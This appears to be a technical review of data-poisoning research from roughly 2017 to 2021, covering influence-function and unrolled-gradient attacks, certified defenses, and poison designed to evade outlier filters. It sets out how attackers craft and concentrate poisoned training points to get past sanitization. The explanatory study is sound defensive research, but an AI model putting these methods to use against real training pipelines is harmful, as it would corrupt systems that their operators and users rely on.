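Jagielski and colleagues also proved that if the number of poisoned points is a fraction α of the number of clean points, the best solution to TRIM's trimming problem fits at least a fraction 1 − α of the clean points with a mean squared error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's training loss. For α = 0.2, this factor is 1.25. The bound applies only to the best solution, which TRIM may not find, and even that solution may fit the remaining clean points badly.

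The experiments also favored TRIM because the attacker had optimized the poison against an undefended model and the defender knew how many poisoned points to expect. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested the second condition by running TRIM with estimates of the poisoned fraction from 0% to 10%. Test error rose both when the estimate was too low, which left some of the poison in, and when it was too high, which made TRIM remove clean points and sometimes useful structure with them.

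## 2017: Influence functions and unrolled training reach neural networks

The earlier attacks all relied on the victim's training loss being convex. A neural network's loss is not convex, and its training usually stops before reaching a minimum. In 2017, two groups attacked neural networks despite this. Koh and Liang chose a victim that retrains only the last layer of a large image classifier, which makes the problem convex. Muñoz-González and colleagues let every layer train and differentiated through the training steps.

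### Changes smaller than a rounding error

Koh and Liang start from a correctly labeled training photograph x and repeat one update:

x ← Π(x + α · sign(dT/dx)).

Here T is the loss on a test image the attacker chose, and dT/dx is the influence gradient. As in the earlier attacks, the attacker retrains the model after every update.

The sign function discards the size of each pixel's derivative, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount α. If the attacker is limited in how far any single pixel may move, this step raises the loss most, to a first approximation. Evasion attacks on trained image classifiers already used the same step.

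Π then moves each pixel back into the range of values that round to its original 8-bit number, a whole number from 0 to 255. Koh and Liang set α to 0.02. An 8-bit level is less than 0.01 wide on either of the usual pixel scales, 0 to 1 or −1 to 1, so each step effectively moves every pixel to the upper or lower edge of its range.

Such a change is invisible, but saving the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round it back to the original and erase the poison. The attacker has to get the unrounded numbers into the victim's training data, so posting the picture on the web would not work. Later clean-label attacks on deep networks allow larger changes.

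### One training image in 1,800

The victim was Inception v3, an image classifier already trained on a large collection of photographs. Koh and Liang froze all of its layers except the top one, which they retrained to tell dogs from fish using 900 images of each. The retrained model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

They attacked each of those 591 images separately, with 100 rounds of the update. Altering a single training image flipped the prediction on 335 of them, or 57%. Altering two training images flipped 77%, and altering ten, or 0.56% of the training set, flipped all but one. Biggio and colleagues had needed visible changes to their poisoned digit, but they were trying to raise the error on all test data, which is harder than flipping one prediction.

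Koh and Liang also attacked 30 test images at once, all photographs of Koh's dog in various poses and settings. They altered one training image to maximize the average loss over the 30, which flipped 16 predictions. The attacker had all 30 photographs while designing the poison, so the result does not show whether the attack would work on new ones.

### Why the frozen layers matter

The frozen lower layers are a fixed function φ that converts an image into a list of features. As Koh and Liang point out, the victim then trains only a logistic regression on those features. That problem is convex, so the influence gradient from the earlier attacks applies unchanged.

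The frozen layers still matter when the attacker converts a change in features into a change in pixels. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of φ(x) with respect to x. The chain rule gives

dT/dx = Jᵀ · dT/dφ,

where dT/dφ is the gradient for logistic regression with φ(x) in place of the input. The attacker can compute this product with one backward pass through the network. The Hessian covers only the parameters of the top layer and leaves out the millions of frozen ones.

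This also helps explain three things that Koh and Liang observed about their attack.

In pixel space, the altered images moved less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the center of its class, but in feature space they moved about as far as the average distance there. J adds up many tiny pixel changes, each with its sign chosen to push the features the same way. Koh and Liang note that a defender might therefore detect the attack by examining the features.

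The attack also pushed images in directions where the training data vary little. Inception v3 passes 2,048 features to its top layer, but there were only 1,800 training images, so in at least 248 directions of feature space the training images have no component. Only the penalty on large parameters limits the poison's effect in those directions. Koh and Liang expect the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

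Ambiguous or mislabeled images made the best starting points. The training image in the 30-photograph attack contained both a dog and a fish, and the model was only 77% confident in its label, compared with 90% for the next most ambiguous training image. In logistic regression, a point's effect on the parameters is proportional to one minus the model's confidence in its label. This factor started at 0.23 for the dog-and-fish image, compared with 0.10 for the next most ambiguous image and 0.01 for an image the model is 99% sure of.

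Koh and Liang tested their attack on a network in which only the top layer is retrained, which is how many practitioners adapt an existing network. If the victim trains every layer, the features also change during training, and the experiment gives little evidence of what effect the poisoned image would have. Koh and Liang did test influence functions on a small convolutional network with all layers trained, but only to predict the effect of removing training points.

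Influence functions can also help a defender. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset with 4,147 training emails, then ranked the emails by how much the loss on each would change if the victim trained without it. Checking emails in that order repaired the dataset with less work than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest loss. The flips were random, however, and an attacker who optimizes the poison could try to avoid a high rank.

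### Differentiating through the training steps

The influence gradient requires a model to be at the exact minimum of its training loss. Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, faced the same requirement in image processing, with models that make each prediction by minimizing a function. He proposed defining the model's output as the optimizer's result after a fixed number of steps. The number must be set in advance because a rule such as "stop when progress slows" can make the result jump when the inputs change slightly.

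Muñoz-González and colleagues applied this idea to poisoning. Suppose the victim trains by gradient descent for K steps with step size η:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇θ F(θₜ, x).

Each step is a smooth function of the one before, so the final parameters θ_K are an explicit function of the poisoned input x. No equation has to hold at the end. Differentiating one step gives

dθₜ₊₁/dx = (I − ηHₜ) dθₜ/dx − (η/n) Mₜ,

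where Hₜ and Mₜ are the Hessian and the mixed derivative at step t. The first term passes on the effect the poisoned point has already had, and the second adds its new pull. Chaining all K steps together is called unrolling.

The attacker only needs the derivative of the test loss, so it is cheaper to work backward from the end, as backpropagation does:

1. set a to the gradient of the test loss at θ_K, and set r to zero;
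2. for each step t from K − 1 down to 0, subtract (η/n) aᵀMₜ from r, then replace a with a − ηHₜa.

At the end, r is the derivative of the test loss with respect to x. The calculation uses only products of Hₜ and Mₜ with a vector, so it never forms or inverts a Hessian.

In the one-parameter model from the first section, with the poisoned point at x = 1, three training steps from θ = 0 with η = 0.25 give θ = 0.333, 0.5 and 0.583, approaching the minimum at 0.667. Working backward from the last step, the contributions to r are 0.069, 0.029 and 0.009, for a total of 0.107, compared with an influence gradient of 0.130. The correct slope for a victim that stops after three steps is 0.107. After ten steps the unrolled gradient is 0.129, so the choice of method hardly matters.

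The two gradients agree in the long run for a general reason. If training stays near the minimum, H and M hardly change, and unrolling gives

dθ_K/dx = −(η/n) [I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹] M.

As K grows, η times the sum in brackets approaches H⁻¹, which gives the influence formula. The 2021 review *Bilevel methods for image reconstruction* also notes that unrolled gradient descent involves computing the same quantities as the implicit method. Koh and Liang use a series of the same form to estimate H⁻¹g from random training examples.

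With a finite K, the missing terms matter most where the loss is flat. In a direction with curvature h, the unrolled gradient captures a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ of the full response. With K = 60, that is more than 99% if ηh = 0.1, but only about 6% if ηh = 0.001. An attacker who simulates 60 steps of a much longer training run would miss most of the response in flat directions, which Koh and Liang's attack exploited.

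### Running the training backward

The backward pass needs θₜ for every step, and storing them all can take too much memory. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) gives the example of a network whose parameters fill about 1 GB and change tens of thousands of times during training, so the full history would take tens of terabytes. The paper proposes recovering the earlier parameters by running training in reverse.

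This reversal works for gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a velocity as well as a position. Subtracting the last movement gives the previous position. The gradient at that position then gives the previous velocity, and the process repeats.

With ordinary computer arithmetic, however, the method "fails utterly", as Maclaurin and colleagues put it. Each training step multiplies the velocity by a factor γ below 1, and rounding discards the last digits. Going backward means repeatedly dividing by γ, which magnifies the errors. With γ = 0.9, an error grows almost 38,000-fold in 100 steps. They solved this by storing only the lost information, which for γ = 0.9 averages about 0.15 bits per parameter per step, roughly 200 times less than a 32-bit number.

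"Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning" (Maclaurin et al., 2015) shows how to tune hyperparameters, the settings of a training procedure, and treats training data the same way. One experiment started from ten blank images, one labeled for each digit. It computed the derivative of the validation loss with respect to each pixel and used it to adjust the images until a model trained on them did well on 10,000 validation images. A poisoner uses the same derivative to increase the loss.

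Muñoz-González and colleagues called their version back-gradient optimization. They reversed plain gradient descent, which has no velocity to subtract, so an exact reversal would have to solve θₜ − η∇θF(θₜ) = θₜ₊₁ for θₜ at each step. Their published algorithm instead approximates θₜ as θₜ₊₁ + η∇θF(θₜ₊₁). In the one-parameter example, three of these backward steps from 0.583 reach 0.385, although training started at 0, and the attack gradient is 0.128 instead of 0.107. The gradient's direction is still correct, and the error shrinks quickly with smaller training steps.

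The reversal was also unnecessary for the largest model they attacked. It had just over 450,000 parameters, so storing 200 steps of its training would have taken about 360 MB.

### Results by victim

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on spam, ransomware and handwritten digits. The spam data record whether each of 54 words appears in an email. The ransomware data cover 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless applications, with 400 yes-or-no facts about what each program does when it runs. The models they attacked included two linear models (logistic regression and Adaline, which minimizes squared error), a small neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, and a convolutional network.

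| Data | Victim | Clean training examples | Poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Logistic regression, Adaline | 100 | 15% of training data | Error rises to as much as 30% |
| Spam | Ten-neuron network | 100 | 15% of training data | Error rises to as much as 25% |
| Ransomware | All three | 100 | Up to 20 points | Similar; the network is about as vulnerable as the linear models |
| Ten digits | Logistic regression | 1,000 | Up to 60 points | Error almost doubles |
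| Ten digits, 8s to be read as 3s | Logistic regression | 1,000 | Up to 40 points | Error on 8s rises from about 20% to 50% |
| Digits 1, 5 and 6 | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 points | Error rises from 2% to 4.3% |
| Digits 1, 5 and 6 | Convolutional network | 1,000 | 10 points | Slight increase, not significant |

The poisoned points began as mislabeled copies, so a person checking the digits could have spotted them. Plain label flips did much less harm on the digits. On the three-digit task, for example, ten random flips raised logistic regression's error only from 2% to 2.1%. The attack that made the model read 8s as 3s had little effect on the other digits, apart from causing slightly more errors on 3s.

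The last row of the table is the only test of a deep network with every layer trained, and the attack essentially failed there. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seem more resilient, at least to less than 1% poison, and listed the lack of a larger evaluation as their main limitation. Their broader statement that neural networks "can be significantly compromised" is based on results from the ten-neuron network.

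The attack may have failed because the network really is harder to poison, because ten points are too few, or because the computed gradient is a poor guide to what full training does. The poisoned images designed against the convolutional network looked the same as the digits they started from, while those designed against logistic regression had visibly changed. Muñoz-González and colleagues compare this with evasion attacks, where tiny changes can fool a deep network, and suggest that the shape of the network's decision function may be responsible. But evasion attacks succeed with invisible changes and this attack failed, so the small changes could equally mean that the optimization made little progress.

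### Poison designed for a different model

The same paper tested transfer, using the spam and ransomware data. The attacker knew the training data but designed the poison on a different type of model from the victim. Points designed on one linear model did about as much damage to the other linear model. They did less, but still noticeable, damage to the ten-neuron network. Points designed on the network had a much weaker effect on the linear models.

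The attack transferred well between similar simple models. On the digits, however, poison designed for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, so an attacker in this experiment could not have used the simpler model to poison the deep one. Poison designed for the convolutional network affected logistic regression about as much as random label flips, which makes sense because the images barely differed from mislabeled copies.

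The 2017 experiments also assumed that the victim's settings stay fixed while the attacker adds poison. Muñoz-González and others later dropped this assumption in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, where the victim uses a small trusted dataset to choose how strongly to penalize large parameters. As the amount of poison grew, the victim chose a stronger penalty, which reduced the damage. The researchers concluded that testing attacks against a fixed penalty overstates how vulnerable learning algorithms are. The defense requires some data that the attacker can't alter.

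### Assumptions, memory and running time

Implicit differentiation, the method behind the influence gradient, uses only the final model, which must be at or very near a minimum where the Hessian is invertible. Unrolling requires neither condition, but the attacker has to simulate the victim's training, including the starting parameters, the step size, the number of steps and, if the victim trains on small batches, their order. These details don't affect the result for a convex model trained to convergence, but they can lead to different final models for a deep network, so a gradient computed along one training path may not hold for another.

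Unrolling can also handle choices that the implicit method can't. *Glocal Hypergradient Estimation with Koopman Operator* (2024) gives the example of the learning rate, which affects the training path but doesn't appear in the equation for the minimum. Derivatives passed through many steps can vanish or explode, according to the same paper.

The memory needed for implicit differentiation doesn't depend on the length of training. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) gives it as the size of the parameters plus the size of whatever is being tuned. Plain unrolling stores a copy of the parameters for every training step. Checkpointing, a common compromise, stores only some of the steps and recomputes the rest. For K steps, according to *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018), this reduces storage from K copies of the parameters to about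 √K but doubles the computation. With 10,000 steps, that means about 100 copies.

The attacker could avoid storing the path by carrying dθₜ/dx forward during training. But this matrix has a row for every parameter and a column for every input value. For one 784-pixel digit and the 450,000-parameter network, it would take up about 1.4 GB of memory, and the calculation would be 784 times slower than the backward pass. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) prefers the backward pass because poisoning involves many input values.

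The implicit method has to finish training and then solve a linear system for every gradient. This was practical for Koh and Liang because they retrained only one layer, so the features of the unaltered images never had to be recomputed. Their single-image attacks alone took 100 rounds on each of 591 test images, or about 59,000 retrainings. Unrolling takes K training steps forward and K back, and each backward step takes a small multiple of the time of a forward one. It saves time mainly when a short simulated run is a good enough substitute for the victim's full training.

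Domke compared the two methods on image tasks. When removing noise from black-and-white images, 15 unrolled steps of the better optimizers gave about the same test error as the implicit method, around 13%, with far fewer gradient evaluations. With only a few steps, unrolling did worse. On a larger task, labeling the parts of outdoor scenes, the implicit method completed only a few rounds of learning within a budget of several days. But Domke's models used the same small number of steps in testing as in training, so cutting the optimization short introduced no mismatch. A poisoner who simulates 60 steps does face a mismatch when the victim trains for thousands.

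Unrolling more steps doesn't always improve results either. *Theseus* (2022), which presents a software library for differentiating through optimization, compared the methods on estimating an object's state from touch. Unrolling's memory use grew in proportion to the number of steps, while the implicit method's stayed at about 22 MB. Unrolling also gave worse results as the number of steps increased, possibly because of numerical errors. The implicit method performed better on test data, but its training loss swung between low and high values.

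## 2017–2018: Influence attacks that pass outlier filters

Biggio and colleagues, Koh and Liang, and Muñoz-González and colleagues all designed their poison for a victim that trains on whatever data it receives. A victim can instead delete examples that look strange before training, a defense called data sanitization. This can catch influence-based poison because the influence gradient often pushes a poisoned point away from the clean data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested existing attacks against common filters, and the filters defeated every one. They then rebuilt the influence attack to get past the filters.

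### Five ways to look for outliers

Each filter gives every training example an anomaly score, and the victim discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class before training. Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the centroids, the average inputs of the two classes, and μ_y for the centroid of the class that an example's label claims. The five scores are:

- distance to the class centroid: ‖x − μ_y‖;
- slab: |(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y)|, which measures distance from the centroid only along the line joining the two centroids;
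- training loss: the loss of the example under a model trained on all the data, without any filtering;
- singular-value: the length of the part of x that lies outside the main directions of the data, where the victim keeps just enough directions to leave less than 5% of the data's total squared length unexplained;
- nearest-neighbor: the distance from the example to its fifth-nearest neighbor.

Distance from the centroid and the slab score can disagree sharply. If the positive centroid is at (2, 0) and the negative one is at (−2, 0), a positive example at (2, 5) is 5 away from its centroid but has a slab score of zero. A positive example at (−1, 0) is only 3 away from its centroid, but it lies most of the way toward the other class and has a slab score of 12. The loss filter resembles the slab filter, except that it measures examples along a direction learned in training instead of the line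 between the centroids. It is also similar to the TRIM defense for regression.

The victim has no clean reference data, so it computes all of these scores from a training set that already contains the poison, which an attacker can exploit.

### A limit on the damage from any attack

A year earlier, the same three researchers had studied defenses in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017). Testing a filter against known attacks doesn't show how well it would stop new ones, so they calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack that passes a given filter.

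Let F be the set of labeled examples that the filter accepts, and assume for now that the poison can't change F. The victim has n clean examples, and the attacker adds εn poisoned ones from F. Choosing the poisoned examples to maximize the test loss after training is the usual bilevel problem, which Steinhardt and colleagues replaced with an easier one.

1. With enough data and a limit on the size of the parameters, the test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
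2. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned points can only raise the total. The victim's training loss on everything is therefore at least its loss on the clean data.
3. The victim minimizes that training loss, so its minimum is no higher than the training loss of any other model θ.
4. For a fixed θ, the worst thing the attacker can do is to put all εn points at the accepted example with the highest loss.

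Together these steps bound the damage by

U(θ) = (average loss on the clean data) + ε · (largest loss on any example in F).

Any θ gives a valid limit, and the defender looks for the θ that gives the lowest one, without retraining. U is convex in θ whenever the loss is, even if F is a discrete set of word counts, so the search doesn't get stuck in local minima.

The algorithm alternates between finding the accepted example that the current model fits worst and adjusting the model to fit the clean data plus that example. After εn rounds, the examples it has found form an attack, and the training loss under this attack is a lower limit on the worst-case training loss. The gap between the upper and lower limits is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse it did per round than the best single model chosen in hindsight. This regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

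A one-parameter model that predicts the sign of θx and is trained with the hinge loss shows how the limit behaves. Half of the clean data are at x = 2 with label +1, and half are at x = −2 with label −1. If the filter accepts only points within 1 of their class centroid, θ = 1 fits every accepted point with zero loss, so U is zero and no attack can succeed. If the filter accepts points within 3, the attacker can place a positive point at −1, where its loss is 1 + θ. With ε = 0.3, the lowest value of U is 0.45, at θ = 0.5. A victim trained on this poison also reaches θ = 0.5, but it still classifies all the clean data correctly with zero loss, so the whole 0.45 is loss on the poison. The limit is informative only when the victim fits the poisoned points well.

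The certificate also depends on two approximations. Step 1 fails if the model overfits, though Steinhardt and colleagues show that a suitable limit on the parameters rules this out for large n. The derivation also assumes that the victim trains on all the clean examples, but in practice the filter removes some of them too. Steinhardt and colleagues set their thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter removed the most extreme 30%. This is far more than the 5% removed in the 2018 work, and it makes the second approximation somewhat less reliable.

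### Digits are hard to poison, film reviews are easy

Steinhardt and colleagues trained linear SVMs on data that had passed through both the distance and slab filters. In their first experiments, the filters used the true centroids, which no real defender knows. An attack that succeeds against this "oracle" defender is likely to threaten real defenders too.

MNIST-1-7, the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and Dogfish, Koh and Liang's set of dog and fish photographs, both resisted poisoning well. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a limit on the average hinge loss also limits the error rate. With 30% poison, the certified limits on the error rate were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. None of the attacks tested pushed the test error above 4%.

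One of those attacks was gradient ascent on the test loss, the method used by Biggio and colleagues and by Mei and Zhu. It did worse than the attack that came with the certificate, apparently because it got stuck in local optima. Mei and Zhu's paper described the attacker's cost as convex, but they told Steinhardt and colleagues that this was a mistake.

Text was much easier to attack. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative using one feature for each of 89,527 words. Adding 3% poison, or 750 reviews, raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The attack also had some success on Enron, a spam dataset with 4,137 training emails and 5,166 words. For both datasets, however, the certified limit was well above the damage the attack achieved, so the worst case remained uncertain.

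Steinhardt and colleagues blame the large number of irrelevant words. Suppose 10,000 features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the two centroids are 4 apart. A typical clean example is then about 100 away from its own centroid. A distance filter that accepts such examples will also accept a poisoned point at the opposite centroid. The slab filter rejects that point, but it restricts only one of the 10,000 directions. In the others, the attacker can place all the poisoned points on the same side, as far out as the clean examples. The displacements of 100 clean examples in random directions add up to a vector of length about 1,000, while those of 100 identical poisoned points add up to 10,000.

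### Poison that moves the filter

A real defender has to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data. If all the poison carries one label and the classes are equally large, poison equal to 30% of the clean data makes up 37.5% of that class. The class centroid then moves 37.5% of the way toward the poison's mean. With a 3% budget, it moves less than 6% of the way.

Steinhardt and colleagues found that the larger shift was enough to defeat the defense. Their attack on the digits placed almost all of the poisoned points at one location. This shifted the centroid and rotated the slab, so the poisoned points could lie far beyond the opposite class's centroid and still pass the filter.

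| Dataset | Centroids in the filter | Poison, as a share of the clean data | Test error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | Up to 30% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | Up to 30% | At most 4% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 23%, from 12% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated | 30% | 40%, from 1% |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 30% | 22%, from 1% |

The digit classifier stayed safe with up to 5% poisoned data, even when the defense used estimated centroids. Few attackers could supply 30% of a victim's data, so the IMDB result is probably more worrying.

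When the filter depends on the poison, the best attack needs at most four distinct points, two in each class. In each pair, one point incurs hinge loss and changes the model, while the other incurs none and only moves the centroid, with no effect on the SVM. The defender's limit is also less reliable, because the set of acceptable attacks is no longer convex and the upper and lower limits are no longer guaranteed to meet.

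Steinhardt and colleagues intended the certificates to help design defenses, not to guarantee a deployed system's performance, because calculating them requires the clean data. The argument also requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover attacks that might steer a neural network's training into a bad local minimum. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) counts these bounds among the guarantees for linear models and develops certificates that extend to neural networks.

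### Following the influence gradient inside the filters

The 2018 attack keeps the influence gradient, −(1/n)gᵀH⁻¹M, and adds a constraint to pass filters that react slowly to poison and a method to evade those that react quickly.

The distance and slab filters change little under poisoning because they summarize each class by its average, which 3% poison can't move far. The attack therefore treats them as fixed constraints and, after each gradient step, replaces the poisoned point with the nearest point that passes the filters. This is projected gradient ascent, which earlier attacks had used only to keep inputs within a permitted range, such as valid pixel values.

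The projection splits the displacement x − μ_y into a part along the line between the centroids and a part at right angles to it. If the point violates only one filter, shortening the whole displacement to the permitted radius or cutting the first part to the slab's limit may be enough. If neither correction satisfies both filters, the nearest accepted point has the first part at the slab's limit and the second part shortened until the displacement's length equals the radius.

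The other three filters depend heavily on individual examples, so the attacker fools them by concentrating the poison in very few places.

Six copies of a poisoned point are enough to evade the nearest-neighbor filter, because each copy has five neighbors at distance zero, however far the group lies from the rest of the data. A defender could easily find and delete exact copies, but points that are only very close together also pass the filter.

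The copies all lie along a single direction, which helps them pass the singular-value filter. If the poison amounts to 3% of the clean data and its points are as long as the average clean point, that direction carries about 2.9% of the total squared length. The filter keeps enough main directions to leave less than 5% of this total unexplained, so it will usually keep the poison's direction too. Little or nothing of the poison then lies outside the main directions.

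The loss filter uses a model that has already trained on the poison. Fitting one strange point lowers the total training loss only slightly, but a model that fits one of 100 copies fits all of them, so concentrated poison is more likely to end up with a low loss. A defender can't rely on finding poison among the examples that the model fits worst.

Because the poison moves the centroids and the accepted region, the attacker recomputes both in each round before projecting the poisoned points back. The rounds otherwise run as in the earlier attacks.

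### Why two distinct points are enough

Concentration would be a poor bargain if it made the poison weaker. Koh and colleagues proved that in an important case it costs nothing.

The theorem applies when the victim discards all training data outside a fixed accepted set, then trains a two-class SVM or logistic regression on the rest. The accepted set for each class must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of accepted inputs is also accepted. Under these conditions, an attacker can replace many different poisoned points with two distinct points, one in each class, and produce the same parameters with no more poison in total. The number of copies of each point may be a fraction.

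The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for logistic regression, with the training loss written as a sum and a fixed penalty on large parameters. Consider the poisoned points xᵢ with the label +1, and let mᵢ = θᵀxᵢ be their margins under the trained model. Each adds −σ(−mᵢ)xᵢ to the training gradient. Write uᵢ for the strength σ(−mᵢ), and replace all of these points with copies of their weighted average,

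x̄ = Σ uᵢxᵢ / Σ uᵢ.

Convexity guarantees that the filter accepts x̄. If m̄ is its margin, then

k = Σ uᵢ / σ(−m̄)

copies of x̄ add exactly the same gradient as the original points did. The total gradient at θ is still zero, and because the training loss is convex, θ is still its minimum. The same replacement works for the class labeled −1.

k never exceeds the original number of points because the function u·log(u/(1 − u)) is convex. For example, two points with margins 2 and −2 have strengths 0.119 and 0.881, which add up to 1. Their weighted average has a margin of −1.52 and a strength of 0.821, so 1.22 copies of it match the combined strength of the two points. Fewer copies are needed because the average gives more weight to points that the model fits badly, and those have the greatest strength.

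The count is simpler for an SVM. Poisoned points beyond the margin have no hinge loss and contribute nothing, so the attacker can drop them. Points with positive hinge loss have a weight of 1, and points exactly on the margin have a weight between 0 and 1. The sum of these weights equals the number of copies needed, and it can't exceed the original number of poisoned points.

Several of the conditions fail in practice. The victim refits its filters to the poisoned data, so the accepted set isn't fixed, and the four-point result above shows that two locations may then be too few. The nearest-neighbor filter accepts scattered patches around the existing data, which don't form a convex set. Emails don't form one either, because averaging two messages can produce fractional word counts. The attacker also has to round a solution such as 1.22 copies of a point to a whole number, although the rounding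 hardly matters with 100 copies.

Even so, the theorem is a good reason to search over two distinct points instead of many. On Enron, where 3% poison is 124 emails with 5,166 features each, this reduces the number of values to optimize from about 640,000 to 10,332.

### Smoothing the corner of the hinge loss

The experiments used SVMs, whose hinge loss has curvature only at its corner. A Hessian computed example by example therefore omits how points on the margin constrain the parameters and includes only the curvature of the regularization term.

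The three-point SVM from the section on support vector machines shows this mistake. Moving the poisoned point slightly to the right left the boundary where it was, because two margin points compensated. With a Hessian that contains only the penalty, the predicted horizontal weight instead falls by 1 for every unit the point moves. An attacker using that number would waste effort moving the point in a direction that doesn't change the boundary.

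Biggio and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping track of the margin points explicitly. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang instead smoothed the loss, with a function that Koh and Liang had used in 2017. In place of max(0, 1 − m), the attacker differentiates

t · log(1 + exp((1 − m)/t)),

where t is a small positive number. As t shrinks, this approaches the hinge loss. The difference is largest at the corner, where it is t·log 2, or about 0.007 for t = 0.01. The curvature there is 1/(4t) = 25, and at a margin of 1.1 it has already dropped to 0.005. The examples near the margin therefore supply almost all of the curvature.

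In the three-point example with t = 0.01, the two margin points raise the relevant entry of the Hessian from 1 to 38.5. The predicted response shrinks from −1 to about −0.03, close to the true value of zero. A smaller t would bring it closer still, but the curvature would then change abruptly whenever an example crossed the margin, and the gradient would be accurate only over tiny steps. A large t makes the calculation stable but gives results for a different loss.

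### Turning fractions into word counts

Gradient ascent produces inputs with fractional word counts, such as 0.1 occurrences of one word and 2.3 of another. No email could have these counts, so a victim that checks for valid inputs would reject them. The 2017 comparison left the gradient attack out of its text experiments for this reason.

Koh and colleagues optimize over fractional counts, then round them at random. A count of 2.3 becomes 3 with a probability of 30% and 2 otherwise, so its expected value is still 2.3. For a linear model, rounding therefore leaves the expected score of the poisoned point unchanged.

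Rounding changes an email's distance from the centroid. Take an email with 500 words at a count of 0.1 each, in a dataset where the centroid is close to zero for all of them. Its squared distance from the centroid is about 5. After rounding, it contains about 50 of the words once each, and the squared distance rises to about 50. An email that was well inside the filter's limit may now be outside it. The attacker has to allow for this during the optimization, for example by applying the limit to the expected squared distance after rounding.

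Rounding can also undo the concentration. If the attacker rounds two copies of that email separately, they will differ in about 90 words. The attacker can keep the copies identical by rounding once and copying the result, but then the whole attack depends on one random draw.

### Results on Enron

Without poison, the SVM misclassified about 3% of the Enron test emails. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised this to 21% according to the text of the 2018 version, or 23% according to a figure caption, when the attacker refitted the filters during the attack. Without refitting, the error reached only 18.3%. The 24% in the abstract is for the paper's attacks as a group, including two faster methods, the KKT and min-max attacks, which avoid the influence gradient.

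So most of the damage doesn't depend on moving the filters, but refitting added about three to five percentage points. The small size of the spam class may help explain this increase. Only 30% of the training emails, about 1,240, are spam. If all 124 poisoned emails are labeled spam, they make up 9% of the class, enough to pull its centroid noticeably toward them.

Removing 5% of each class can leave poison behind when the poisoned class is small. In a spam class of about 1,365 emails, 124 of them poisoned, the victim removes only 68. Even a filter that ranked every poisoned email as more suspicious than every clean one would leave 56 poisoned emails in place. If the poison carried the other label, the victim would remove about 150 emails from that class, and the same filter could catch all the poison. A stricter threshold would remove more poison, but it would also remove more clean data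 when there is no attack.

Enron is a favorable target because it has thousands of features and few examples, so beating five filters on it doesn't show that filtering is useless on other data. The digits and the dog and fish photographs better indicate how well a filter can work when classes are well separated. On those datasets, the 2017 work had certified low damage, at least for small poisoning budgets.

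The influence attack sometimes got stuck in a local optimum, and Koh and colleagues thought it needed too much computation for large datasets. The faster methods raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 29% with 3% poison, despite the filters. *Certified Defenses* had reached 23% error with the same amount of poison, against a defender that knew the true centroids.

The journal version of the paper, by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021), also warns that a second defense, a stronger penalty on large parameters, can make the attack more harmful. The penalty limits the influence of any single example, but it also makes the victim less able to fit a small group of poisoned points without disturbing the rest of the model. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, a stronger penalty reduced the damage, but that victim had trusted data for checking each penalty strength. A defender without such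 data has no easy way to tell whether a stronger penalty will reduce the damage or increase it.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which proposes a different kind of defense, cites the 2018 attack as evidence that outlier filters are easy to break. These filters rely on poisoned points lying far from clean data, but an attacker can place the points near one another or optimize them to avoid detection.

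### An attacker who knows the test set

The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the victim's training procedure and the test set. The defender doesn't know the test set or which training examples are clean. Knowing the test set is an unusually large advantage because the attacker can raise the error on the same examples used to measure the attack's success.

Koh and colleagues give the usual worst-case justification, which they call "security by design", and add that an attacker with a particular goal actually knows the test data. For example, someone who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every page from one website has chosen those pages, but the defender doesn't know which website it will be. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that a defender shouldn't rely on keeping its method secret, because determined attackers can often reverse-engineer a system.

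The website example fits a targeted attack better than it fits the Enron experiment, where the attacker wanted to raise the error on email in general. A real spammer with that aim would have to work from a sample of similar messages. Koh and colleagues found that in this case, an attacker without the test data can still build strong indiscriminate attacks. The assumption that the attacker knows the training data and the filters is harder to drop, because the attacker needs both to calculate where the accepted region ends. The best poison often lies right at the edge of that region, so a small error in the estimate could make the filters reject every copy.

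## 2018–2023: Faster attacks on linear models without the inverse Hessian

On the Enron emails, the influence attack took almost five hours to raise the spam filter's error to 17%. Each round retrains the victim model, solves a linear system with the Hessian, and projects the poisoned points back into the region that the sanitization defenses accept. The attack can still stop at a poor local optimum. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* also introduced two attacks that don't use the influence gradient. In both, the attacker first chooses a corrupted model for the victim to learn.

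### Decoy parameters

In a bilevel attack, the attacker doesn't know in advance which trained parameters poisoning can produce. If the attacker chooses the parameters first, they no longer have to solve the inner problem and only need to find poisoned points that make those parameters minimize the training loss. Koh and colleagues call the chosen values decoy parameters.

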